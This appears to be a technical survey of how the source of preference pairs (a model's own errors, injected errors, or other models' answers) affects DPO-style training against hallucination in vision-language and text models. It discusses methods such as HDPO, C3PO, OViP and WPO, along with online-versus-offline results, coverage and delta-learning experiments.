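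In the CSR paper, Zhou and colleagues also compared the probabilities a model gives to injected errors and to its own, which the studies in the previous section did not do. They had GPT-4 insert errors that were meant to be hard to spot into 500 preferred answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and compared the probabilities LLaVA gives to these altered answers and to its own rejected ones. The altered answers were easier to tell apart from the preferred answers than the rejected ones were, which supports the premise that injected errors are less typical of the model. But the comparison covers whole answers, so it can't separate the effect of the false words from that of GPT-4's phrasing. They also didn't train a model on each set to see which taught it more, and they claim only partial support for their view.

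### Making the model fail

A model may answer an easy prompt correctly every time, leaving no error to build a pair from. To induce errors, POVID's second stage adds noise to the image, and bias-driven hallucination sampling hides most of it. Bootstrapped preference optimization (BPO), from Pi and colleagues, combines noise with a kind of injection. According to *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), BPO uses the language model inside the vision-language model to insert errors into correct answers. The inserted details should therefore be ones the trained model would predict from the words, like the fork beside the broccoli.

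HDPO, a method by Fu and colleagues, provokes errors in three ways. The preferred answers all come from existing captions that GPT-4V or ChatGPT wrote or improved, and LLaVA-1.5-7B generates the rejected ones.

For about 10,000 pairs, they hide the parts of the image that the model attends to most. They score each of the image's vectors $v$ by the attention it receives from the last token, averaged over the $h$ attention heads of an early layer:

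$$\mathrm{score}(v)=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}A_j(\text{last},v)$$

The model then answers using only the 500 vectors with the lowest scores. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 vectors, so this removes only about an eighth of them, but they are the ones the model would have relied on most.

Another 6,000 pairs target long answers, where hallucinations are more common. Fu and colleagues cut the last two sentences from a long correct caption and have LLaVA continue it three times in a row. Because LLaVA tends to end its captions quickly, they prompt it with phrases such as "Moreover" or "There is something else that needs to be mentioned", which make it add details when it has little left to describe.

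For the last 6,000 pairs, GPT-4o-mini rewrites a correct caption so that it contradicts the image, and the false caption goes before the question. The answer LLaVA gives when misled by this caption becomes the rejected one. The false caption stays in the prompt during training, so the model learns to answer correctly despite it.

| Pairs used in training | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER yes/no F1 |
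|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.4 | 14.2 | 7.6 | 74.5 |
| misleading text only | 51.2 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 78.1 |
| misleading text and long answers | 28.4 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 78.9 |
| all three kinds | 16.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 84.1 |

The amount of data grows from row to row, so the table doesn't show which kind is best. But 6,000 pairs with misleading text improved only the yes/no answers and not ordinary captions, even though the trained model had made all of the errors itself. When Fu and colleagues put false text in front of 200 AMBER prompts, the fully trained model hallucinated in 52.0% of its answers, compared with 85.1% before training. It had learned to resist misleading text, which is a different skill from describing a picture when there is no such text.

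### Are provoked errors the model's own?

In HDPO's pairs with hidden image parts, the model writes the rejected answer from a damaged image, but the DPO loss uses that answer's probability given the intact image. Suppose the model says "fork" with probability 0.8 when it can't see the plate. If it still says "fork" with probability 0.6 when given the intact image, "fork" is the right error to reject. If that probability is only 0.001, rejecting "fork" teaches the model no more than rejecting GPT-4V's "fishing pole". Neither HDPO nor any of the methods below reports the probability with the intact image, though measuring it would take only one extra pass of the model over each answer.

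The kind of damage matters. In a smaller test with 6,000 GPT-4V captions as the preferred answers, Fu and colleagues compared hiding the most attended vectors with adding heavy noise. Noise raised CHAIRs from 51.2 to 62.8 and the AMBER hallucination rate from 35.1% to 47.5%. Hiding the vectors lowered them slightly, to 48.2 and 32.0%. The noise result fits the warning from POVID's designers about strong noise, since this test used a noise step of 800 and POVID used 500.

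Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, use provoked errors alongside ordinary ones. They work with reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. Their method, C3PO, first fine-tunes the model on its own reasoning with the least informative tenth of the tokens removed. The fine-tuned model then writes three rejected answers for every prompt:

- one under normal conditions
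- one with 30% of the image masked
- one under an instruction to rely on language habits and "intentionally introduce hallucinations"

An external model, Qwen3-VL, corrects the ordinary reasoning with as few changes as possible. The corrected reasoning is then shortened in the same way and followed by the dataset's answer, and the result is preferred to all three.

Errors that a model makes on request seem a poor guide to the ones it makes when trying to be accurate. The ablation doesn't separate these errors from those provoked by masked images, but it does show their combined effect. On a model called Orsta-R1, CHAIRs was 40.7 before training, 37.0 with ordinary errors alone and 35.3 with all three kinds. The two provoked kinds account for 1.7 points of that drop, or about five of the 300 test captions, although they make up two thirds of the rejected answers. They helped somewhat more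 on CHAIRi, which fell from 7.9 to 6.9.

The gains are also much smaller than those on LLaVA. Across five reasoning models, C3PO lowered CHAIRs by 1.7 to 5.4 points. RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO, which Fang and colleagues adapted to the same models, sometimes raised it. These methods may therefore improve newer models less than we would expect from results on LLaVA-1.5.

### Finding errors during training

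SENTINEL, by Peng and colleagues (2025), checks for errors one sentence at a time. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and object detectors check which ones mention objects that aren't in the image. Each pair combines a correct candidate, which is preferred, with a false one. Both sentences follow the same text, which should limit the squeezing effect where they first diverge. Working sentence by sentence also targets a hallucination before later sentences can build on it.

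*OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its pairs during training. At each step, the current model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and an external language model scores them against a reference answer. OViP keeps a pair if the preferred answer scores high enough, the rejected one scores low enough, and the gap between them is large enough. If all 16 answers are poor, the reference answer becomes the preferred one.

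OViP then makes a second image for the pair. A language model describes a scene in which the rejected answer would be true, and an image generator generates it. In the example of the woman on the phone, the generated image would include a bench. An extra loss term trains the model to give the correct caption a higher probability with the real photograph than with the generated image.

Liu and colleagues build pairs continuously so that the data matches the model's errors as they change. They measure progress by adding up improvements on five benchmarks, with the untrained model at zero. Training on fresh answers beat training on answers collected beforehand by at least four points, and all the methods with fixed data got worse in later rounds. Refreshing the data once wasn't enough, since a model that trained on an existing dataset and then on one new batch of its own answers scored 1.31,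 compared with 1.65 for ordinary DPO.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the image pairs. In one ablation, the index was 4.32 for the full method, 4.23 without the text pairs, and −2.29 without the image pairs. So rejecting the model's own current errors in text, as Yang and colleagues' argument would suggest, added almost nothing to the image pairs and did harm by itself. The drawn pictures also depend on the model's errors, but image pairs can help without this. In another test, with its own scaling, the drawn pictures gave an index of 10.88, and random crops of the original photograph gave 9.76.

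### Errors that every answer contains

Ranking only works if the answers differ. Suppose the model mentions a false bench in a share $q$ of its captions for a photograph. Two independent samples differ about the bench with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

For $q=0.6$ this is 0.48, so nearly half of the pairs could teach the model something about the bench. For the red umbrella, which the model would write once in 160,000 captions, this is about one in 80,000. Sampling therefore avoids errors the model doesn't make, without anyone checking for them.

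It also misses the errors that the model nearly always makes. If an answer mentions the bench with probability $q=0.99$, only 2% of pairs differ about it, and in a set of 16 samples, all 16 mention it 85% of the time. When both answers in a pair mention the bench, DPO raises its probability in one and lowers it in the other, and much of the effect cancels, so these errors get the least training.

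Fixing errors that appear in every sample requires information from outside the samples. OViP's reference answers provide it, but only when all the samples score badly. OPA-DPO and AVES-DPO correct a single answer, so they can remove an invented object, such as a bench, even when every sample mentions it. Pairs built from provoked errors don't require the samples to disagree either, as long as the preferred answer comes from elsewhere.

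The preferred answer can also contain errors that the rejected one doesn't. RLAIF-V ranks an answer with two false claims above one with three, even if the claims are different, and training then makes the two false claims more likely. OViP's quality threshold reduces this risk, as does the classifier method's requirement that the preferred answer be classified as free of hallucination, but both discard some prompts.

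A judge can only reject errors that it recognises. CSR judges LLaVA's responses with CLIP, which uses the same kind of image encoder, so a detail that the encoder loses is missing for both models. When OmniLMM judges itself with yes/no questions, it can accept its own false claim about the image. OViP's judge relies on the reference answer, so it may mark down a true detail that the reference omits. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3-VL failed to correct some of the reasoning in C3PO's data, even with the image and a correct answer.

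### Do these models just say less?

Fu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both measured coverage on AMBER for several versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Tested by | Model | Coverage | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | untrained | 51.8 | 7.6 |
| | CSR | 45.0 | 3.8 |
| | HDPO | 50.2 | 3.3 |
| | BPO | 58.8 | 5.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | untrained | 50.0 | 7.1 |
| | RLAIF-V | 49.8 | 3.1 |
| | OPA-DPO | 45.2 | 2.4 |
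| | HALVA | 52.9 | 5.7 |
| | OViP | 51.1 | 4.0 |

A rough calculation shows how much omission could explain. Let $h$ be the hallucination rate before training. If the model mentions a fraction $f$ as many objects as before and each is as likely to be false as before, the new rate is about

$$1-(1-h)^f$$

CSR mentions 13% fewer of the real objects, which alone would lower the rate from 35.1% to about 31%. The measured rate was 16.9%, so omission explains only a small part of the drop. It explains even less for RLAIF-V. In Yang and colleagues' test, RLAIF-V's coverage was 50.4%, against 51.6% for the untrained model. That difference would lower the rate from 34.7% to about 34%, but the measured rate was 16.2%.

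The formula probably understates the effect, because false objects tend to come late in a description, so a model that stops early leaves out more of them. SENTINEL's results need particular caution because in another comparison its coverage was 43.7%, against 50.5% for the untrained model, a loss about as large as CSR's.

BPO also looks better after the same correction. Its hallucination rate was 33.5%, only slightly below the original 35.1%, but it mentioned many more real objects. At the old error rate, descriptions this long would have contained a hallucination about 39% of the time.

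Fu and colleagues also asked for 800-word descriptions, which makes it harder to score well by stopping early. The model trained with HDPO covered about as many objects as the untrained model (54.7% against 54.4%) but hallucinated in 21.4% of its descriptions instead of 45.1%. For HDPO, at least, the drop in hallucinations can't be mainly due to saying less.

Coverage seems to depend more on the preferred answers than on where the errors come from. In the test comparing noise with hidden vectors, both models trained on GPT-4V's detailed captions, and their coverage rose from 51.8% to 58.7% and 57.3%, although one hallucinated much more and the other slightly less. When the model writes both answers, the preferred one can only mention what the model already detects, and a score like RLAIF-V's doesn't reward it for detecting more.

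Liu and colleagues argue that leaving out an object is also a kind of hallucination, so they use F1, the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentioned objects that are real. HALVA, whose training errors all come from Gemini, has the highest F1 of the 7B models they tested. On their overall index it scores 9.08, just behind OViP's 9.58 after one epoch and far ahead of RLAIF-V (1.37) and OPA-DPO (−5.60).

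That ranking depends as much on the measure as on the methods. When coverage is near 50% and over 90% of the mentioned objects are real, one extra point of coverage raises F1 about three and a half times as much as a one-point drop in CHAIR. On Object HalBench, HALVA still put a false object into 43.4% of its descriptions, compared with 9.35% for RLAIF-V. Someone who can't tolerate false objects would therefore choose RLAIF-V, which was trained on its own errors, though HALVA, which was trained on injected errors, might suit someone who wants complete descriptions.

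RLAIF-V and HALVA both lost some general ability. Over four benchmarks that don't target hallucination, RLAIF-V's accuracy fell by a total of 6.74 points and HALVA's by 7.36. OViP was 0.88 points above the untrained model after one epoch and 1.01 points below it after two.

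## Do text-only language models show the same effect?

Text-only models partly show the same effect. In experiments, they usually learn more from judgments of their own current answers than from a fixed set of pairs, but they can also improve a lot from pairs written entirely by other models. These experiments test only the broader claim that preference data should resemble what the trained model would write, because they don't use injected errors.

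### Fresh answers against a fixed dataset

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with two versions of DPO. The offline version used existing datasets of answers that people had ranked. In the online version, the model being trained wrote two new answers at every step, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, picked the better one. Human raters then compared the two trained models.

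| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| summarization | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The online model wrote longer summaries, but raters also preferred its summaries to offline ones of the same length. Two other losses, IPO and SLiC, gave similar results.

But the comparison changes the judge as well as the writer, and the choice of judge strongly affects the result. With PaLM 2-XS as judge in the summarization task, the online model won only 35.8% of comparisons with the offline one, as rated by Gemini Pro. It won 46.7% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S as judge and 82.1% with PaLM 2-L. Fresh answers therefore didn't make up for a weak judge. A fairer test would also have used PaLM 2-L to relabel the fixed dataset.

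Online training also beat offline DPO with a weak judge. When PaLM 2-XS judged PaLM 2-S's answers during training on the helpfulness task, the online model won 59.4% of comparisons with the offline DPO model.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. The first exists from the start if another model wrote the data. The second grows during training because the model changes while the data stays the same. Fine-tuning on the dataset before DPO reduces only the first. In the summarization experiment, the offline model's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online model's kept rising.

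### What explains the gap?

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training with the same preference information and the same IPO loss. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled four public datasets, and they treated its labels as the truth. The offline runs trained directly on the labelled pairs. For the online runs, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged new answers. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally did better, by a wide margin on summarization and helpful dialogue and a smaller one on the other two datasets.

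They had first fine-tuned the starting model on both answers of every pair, so the fixed data was already close to what the model would write. The result is therefore good evidence for refreshing the data during training, but weak evidence that another model's answers are a poor place to start. It also suggests that making the data familiar first, as OPA-DPO does, doesn't remove the need for fresh answers later.

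Tang and colleagues then considered several explanations. One was that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this one, they saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them offline. This model did hardly better than one trained on the original dataset, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. So the timing of a pair matters as well as its content, and the model seems to learn most from a pair while it is likely to write those answers itself. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the timing needn't be exact.

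Better answers didn't close the gap either. The researchers generated a dataset with the final online model, which had been trained from the starting model and had a high win rate. Training the starting model on this dataset improved it only slightly.

Taking at least one answer in each pair from the starting model did help. Pairs that combined its answers with those of the online model after 800 steps worked better than pairs from the online model after 800 and 4,000 steps. The preference model labeled each pair, and the paper doesn't report how often it rejected the starting model's answer. It presumably did so most of the time, because the 800-step model probably wrote the better answer in most pairs. If so, the result supports Yang and colleagues' emphasis on the model's own errors.

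The rejected answer may also explain why order matters. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better answer of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. This fits the squeezing effect, because training against an answer does the most harm when the model rarely writes it, and supervised fine-tuning doesn't train against any answer. Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

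They also found that the offline models were better at ranking the dataset's answers but worse at writing their own. The offline models identified the better answer in the original pairs 60% to 70% of the time, while the online models did so less than 50% of the time. A falling preference loss is therefore a poor guide to what a model will write.

The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as models got larger. The largest model had 11 billion parameters, so the trend is weak evidence about today's biggest models.

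### Coverage

Theoretical results about preference training often assume that the data covers every answer the trained model could give. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the writer of the data gives answer $y$. One way to measure coverage is the largest ratio

$$C=\max_y\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

If the trained model can give an answer that the writer never gives, $C$ is infinite, and the data puts no direct limit on that answer's probability. Xu and colleagues give an example of this, in which a third answer is missing from the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that poor coverage also explains why training on their high-quality pairs produced a much worse model than the one that wrote the pairs. In theory, the trained model should have been slightly better.

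A finite ratio can still be too large. Suppose the trained model adds a false bench to 60% of its captions for a certain kind of photograph, and the model that wrote the data does so in 0.1%. The ratio is 600. For these photographs, 10,000 captions from the model that wrote the data would contain about ten examples of the error, while 10,000 from the trained model would contain about 6,000.

If the current model writes the data, $C$ is 1, but this guarantees only that the data contains the model's usual answers. Training also requires better answers. A strong external generator can supply these while leaving out the trained model's errors, so using both sources can provide both kinds of example.

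Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, examine these two needs separately. They ask whether the best answers are already likely under the reference model, and whether the dataset resembles what that model writes. In their controlled experiments, the reward depends only on an answer's length:

- In the first task, shorter is always better, so the best answers are rare under the reference model.
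- In the second, the best length is 203 tokens, the average in the dataset, so good answers are common.
- In the third, shorter is better again, but the researchers cut most of the dataset's answers short so that they no longer resemble the model's.

They trained models with PPO and varied how old the sampled answers were when the model learned from them. Each update used 64 answers, but the model could write up to 256 at a time, so some updates used answers from an earlier version of the model. In the first task, fresher answers brought answer length down faster. In the second, freshness made little difference. Fresh answers helped most clearly in the third, where the dataset was least like the model's own answers.

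So on-policy sampling should matter most if the model rarely gives good answers. But the length experiments make gradual progress easy, because a model can learn to prefer its shorter answers, then sample still shorter ones, and so on. A caption, though, either mentions the false bench or doesn't, so there are no half-correct captions to lead a model gradually away from an error it nearly always makes.

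Ordinary DPO on the fixed dataset also worked in the third task. It shortened the model's answers much more than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers did, even though many answers in the dataset were unlikely under the reference model. This contradicts the claim that DPO can't learn from such answers. DPO on freshly sampled pairs worked even better.

### Successful training on other models' answers

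Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of answers from many models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They followed the procedure behind Zephyr, an open chat model, and started from a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on conversations written by GPT-3.5. DPO improved the model's reward far more than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers did.

During this training, the preferred answers became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. With a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, and pairs from the AlpacaFarm benchmark, both became less probable. Tajwar and colleagues think the difference comes from the larger model's capacity and from greater differences in meaning between UltraFeedback's answers. The earlier fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's text may also have helped, because it had trained the model on similar answers. Whatever the cause, DPO can make a preferred answer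 more probable even when the model being trained didn't write it.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, go further and use pairs of answers written by two models, neither of them better overall than the model being trained. They propose that a difference in quality between the answers can be enough for the model to learn from. They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Two smaller models answered each of 271,000 prompts, and the answer from the larger of the two always counted as preferred, without a judge.

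| Preference data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| none | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| original Tülu 3 data, ranked by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

Training Tülu on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs worked as well as training it on the original data, which uses much stronger models. Tülu wrote none of these Qwen answers, so a model can learn a lot from pairs written entirely by other models. The experiment has no run in which Tülu wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers, so it doesn't rule out that the source matters.

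A small experiment on formatting shows how weak answers can improve a stronger model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers preferred to two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 1.1. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the two answers, well past the number of headings in either. The same mechanism would amplify an unwanted difference, such as one in writing style.

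Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. So a model can gain from rejecting a weaker model's mistakes, although the gain here was small.

The difference in quality between the two answers mattered more than the quality of the preferred answer, at least once the preferred answer was about as good as the trained model's. In 21 pairings of Qwen models, larger differences gave better results up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. But Tülu got worse in the two pairings where Qwen 72B's answer was preferred to one from the 32B or 14B model. Training made both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely. The researchers suspect that this taught Tülu to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much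 better than its own.

### What the proof assumes

Geng and colleagues also prove that weak pairs can help in logistic regression, a simple model that chooses between two labels. Here each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to a correct vector $\theta^*$. Write $\alpha_0$ for the cosine of the trained model's angle to $\theta^*$, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for those of the models that supply the preferred and rejected labels. For one example with features $x$ and labels $y_c$ and $y_r$, each 0 or 1, the training step is

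$$(y_c-p)x-(y_r-p)x=(y_c-y_r)x$$

where $p$ is the probability that the trained model gives to label 1. It cancels, as it did in the example with the plate and the fork. Averaged over many examples, the step points along the difference between the two label-writers' directions, and it improves the trained model if

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\langle u_0,u_\Delta\rangle>0$$

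The vector $u_0$ is the part of the trained model's direction perpendicular to $\theta^*$, so it represents the model's errors. The vector $u_\Delta$ is the corresponding part of the difference between the label-writers. The first term is positive whenever the preferred writer is more accurate. The second term does harm only if $u_\Delta$ points in the same direction as the trained model's errors, and two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Errors unrelated to the trained model's own therefore do little damage.

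The same formula shows why a model would learn more from rejected responses that contain its own errors. With $\alpha_0=0.7$, $\alpha_c=0.6$ and $\alpha_r=0.5$, the trained model is the most accurate of the three. If both writers' errors are unrelated to its own, $\kappa$ is 0.051. If only the rejected writer's errors overlap with the trained model's, with a cosine of 0.5, the second term raises $\kappa$ to about 0.27, so a small step helps about five times as much.

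This supports the milder objection to injected errors, that they teach less but still teach something. We can't tell from the proof how much less they teach a language model, because it assumes a single correct direction, so improvement on one example carries over to all the others. That may not happen with captions.

### Safety training and pairs with two writers

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares sources of preference data for six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On general prompts, the source hardly mattered. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks, for example, stayed between 56% and 58% regardless of the source.

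The differences were large on safety prompts. The researchers trained each model with DPO on 10,000 prompts, then gave it 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4o rated as most harmful. The table shows the results averaged over the six models.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Most harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| trained model's | trained model's | 14.3% |
| best of 11 models | worst of 11 models | 22.2% |
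| existing dataset's | existing dataset's | 25.7% |
| best of 6 models | worst of 6 models | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o's | trained model's | 53.8% |
| larger open model's | trained model's | 54.8% |
| existing dataset's | trained model's | 56.5% |

A reward model chose the best and worst answers in the first, second and fourth rows. Pairs written entirely by the trained model gave the safest results, as Yang and colleagues would expect. The third and last rows both use the dataset's preferred answers and differ only in their rejected answers. Replacing other models' rejected answers with the trained model's own more than doubled the rate of harmful answers, which Yang and colleagues would not expect. A similar swap in the RLAIF-V study had mixed results.

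Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of the mixed pairs to how easily the preferred and rejected answers can be told apart. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the trained model wrote the rejected ones, a simple linear classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly. The DPO loss fell close to zero within a few steps, yet the models didn't become safe. When the trained model wrote both answers, the groups overlapped and the loss fell slowly. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs whose answers were moderately easy to separate. If the answers in a pair are too hard to separate, they may not differ enough in safety, or the pair's label may be wrong.

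The researchers couldn't identify the cue that the models were using, but it was less obvious than length, formatting or relevance to the prompt. One model gave harmful answers to 51% of the requests when the dataset's answers were preferred to the trained model's. The figure was 49% when the researchers matched the average lengths of the answers, 60% when they removed odd formatting, and 53% when they paired only answers that were equally relevant to the prompt.

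Wrong labels could be another explanation. In the last three rows, the trained model's answer counted as worse because that model wrote it. These models had already received some safety training, so some of their rejected answers were probably sound refusals, and training against those would make a model less safe. A reward model that compared the two answers could catch such cases. Wang and colleagues describe a version with this check but don't include it in their full table of safety results.

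Whether training on a model's own answers works better than training on answers from a pool of models also depends on the measure. On a second measure, based on keywords, an average of 54% of answers were harmful after training on the model's own pairs, compared with 36% after training on pairs from all 11 models. Training on the mixed pairs still led to the most harmful answers, at 77% to 86%.

### Weighting pairs by their likelihood

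Developers who already have a dataset from other models can give more weight to the pairs that the trained model would be likely to write. *WPO* (2024), short for weighted preference optimization, does this by multiplying each pair's loss by the joint probability of its answers. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

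where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward from DPO. An unlikely answer on either side reduces the pair's influence.

The raw probabilities of whole answers are too small to serve as weights, so a weight has to correct for length, for instance by averaging over tokens. Like the cooling weight, a length-corrected weight would fail to detect a typical injected error. The umbrella caption would get a factor of 0.54 and the model's own caption 0.50.

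The weighting also isn't an exact correction for the change of writer. To make averages over one model's answers match averages over another's, one has to divide by the probability that the original writer gave each answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,g(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[g(y)\big]$$

This holds for any quantity $g$, provided that $\mu$ covers every answer the trained model can give. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that WPO omits the denominator, which is correct only if the original writer was equally likely to give every answer. WPO still consistently outperformed DPO in that paper's experiments. With or without the denominator, weighting cannot recover an error that is missing from the dataset, because there is no example of it to weight.

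The best results in *WPO* came from combining the trained model's answers with other models' answers, and it mattered more for the rejected answers to come from the trained model than for the preferred ones to. The coverage argument predicts this if the other models supply better answers and the trained model supplies the errors to remove. The safety experiments show that this combination can also fail badly, so including the model's own errors isn't enough to make a pair good.

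### Scoring the trained model's own text

On-policy distillation takes only judgments from the stronger model. The trained model writes an answer, and at each position a stronger model, the teacher, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then reduces the divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big]\right]$$

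Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher. In the earlier example, the model has written "There are a knife and", and gives "plate" a probability of 0.35, "fork" 0.60 and "fishing pole" 0.05. If the teacher gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the divergence is 1.16 nats. "Fork" contributes 1.49, "plate" contributes −0.33, and "fishing pole" contributes nothing because both models give it the same probability. An error counts in proportion to how often the trained model would make it, so errors it hardly ever makes have little effect on training.

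This method also doesn't need two different answers. Even if every sample contains the same error, the teacher can give the false word a low probability. But the method needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and in this form both models must use the same tokens. The teacher also has to continue text it might never have written itself, so its probabilities may be less reliable after a strange sentence.

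A stronger model can instead score whole answers, which doesn't require access to its probabilities. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies this to a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which learns to write plans for experiments in AI alignment research. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the plans and gives each a written assessment and a score. The paper treats training directly on these scores as the upper limit for performance but too expensive for normal use, so Haiku also acts as the grader, guided by Opus's written comments. The experiment measures how much expert judgment the trained model needs. It doesn't test whether plans written by Opus would have taught the model less, because the model writes all the graded plans itself.
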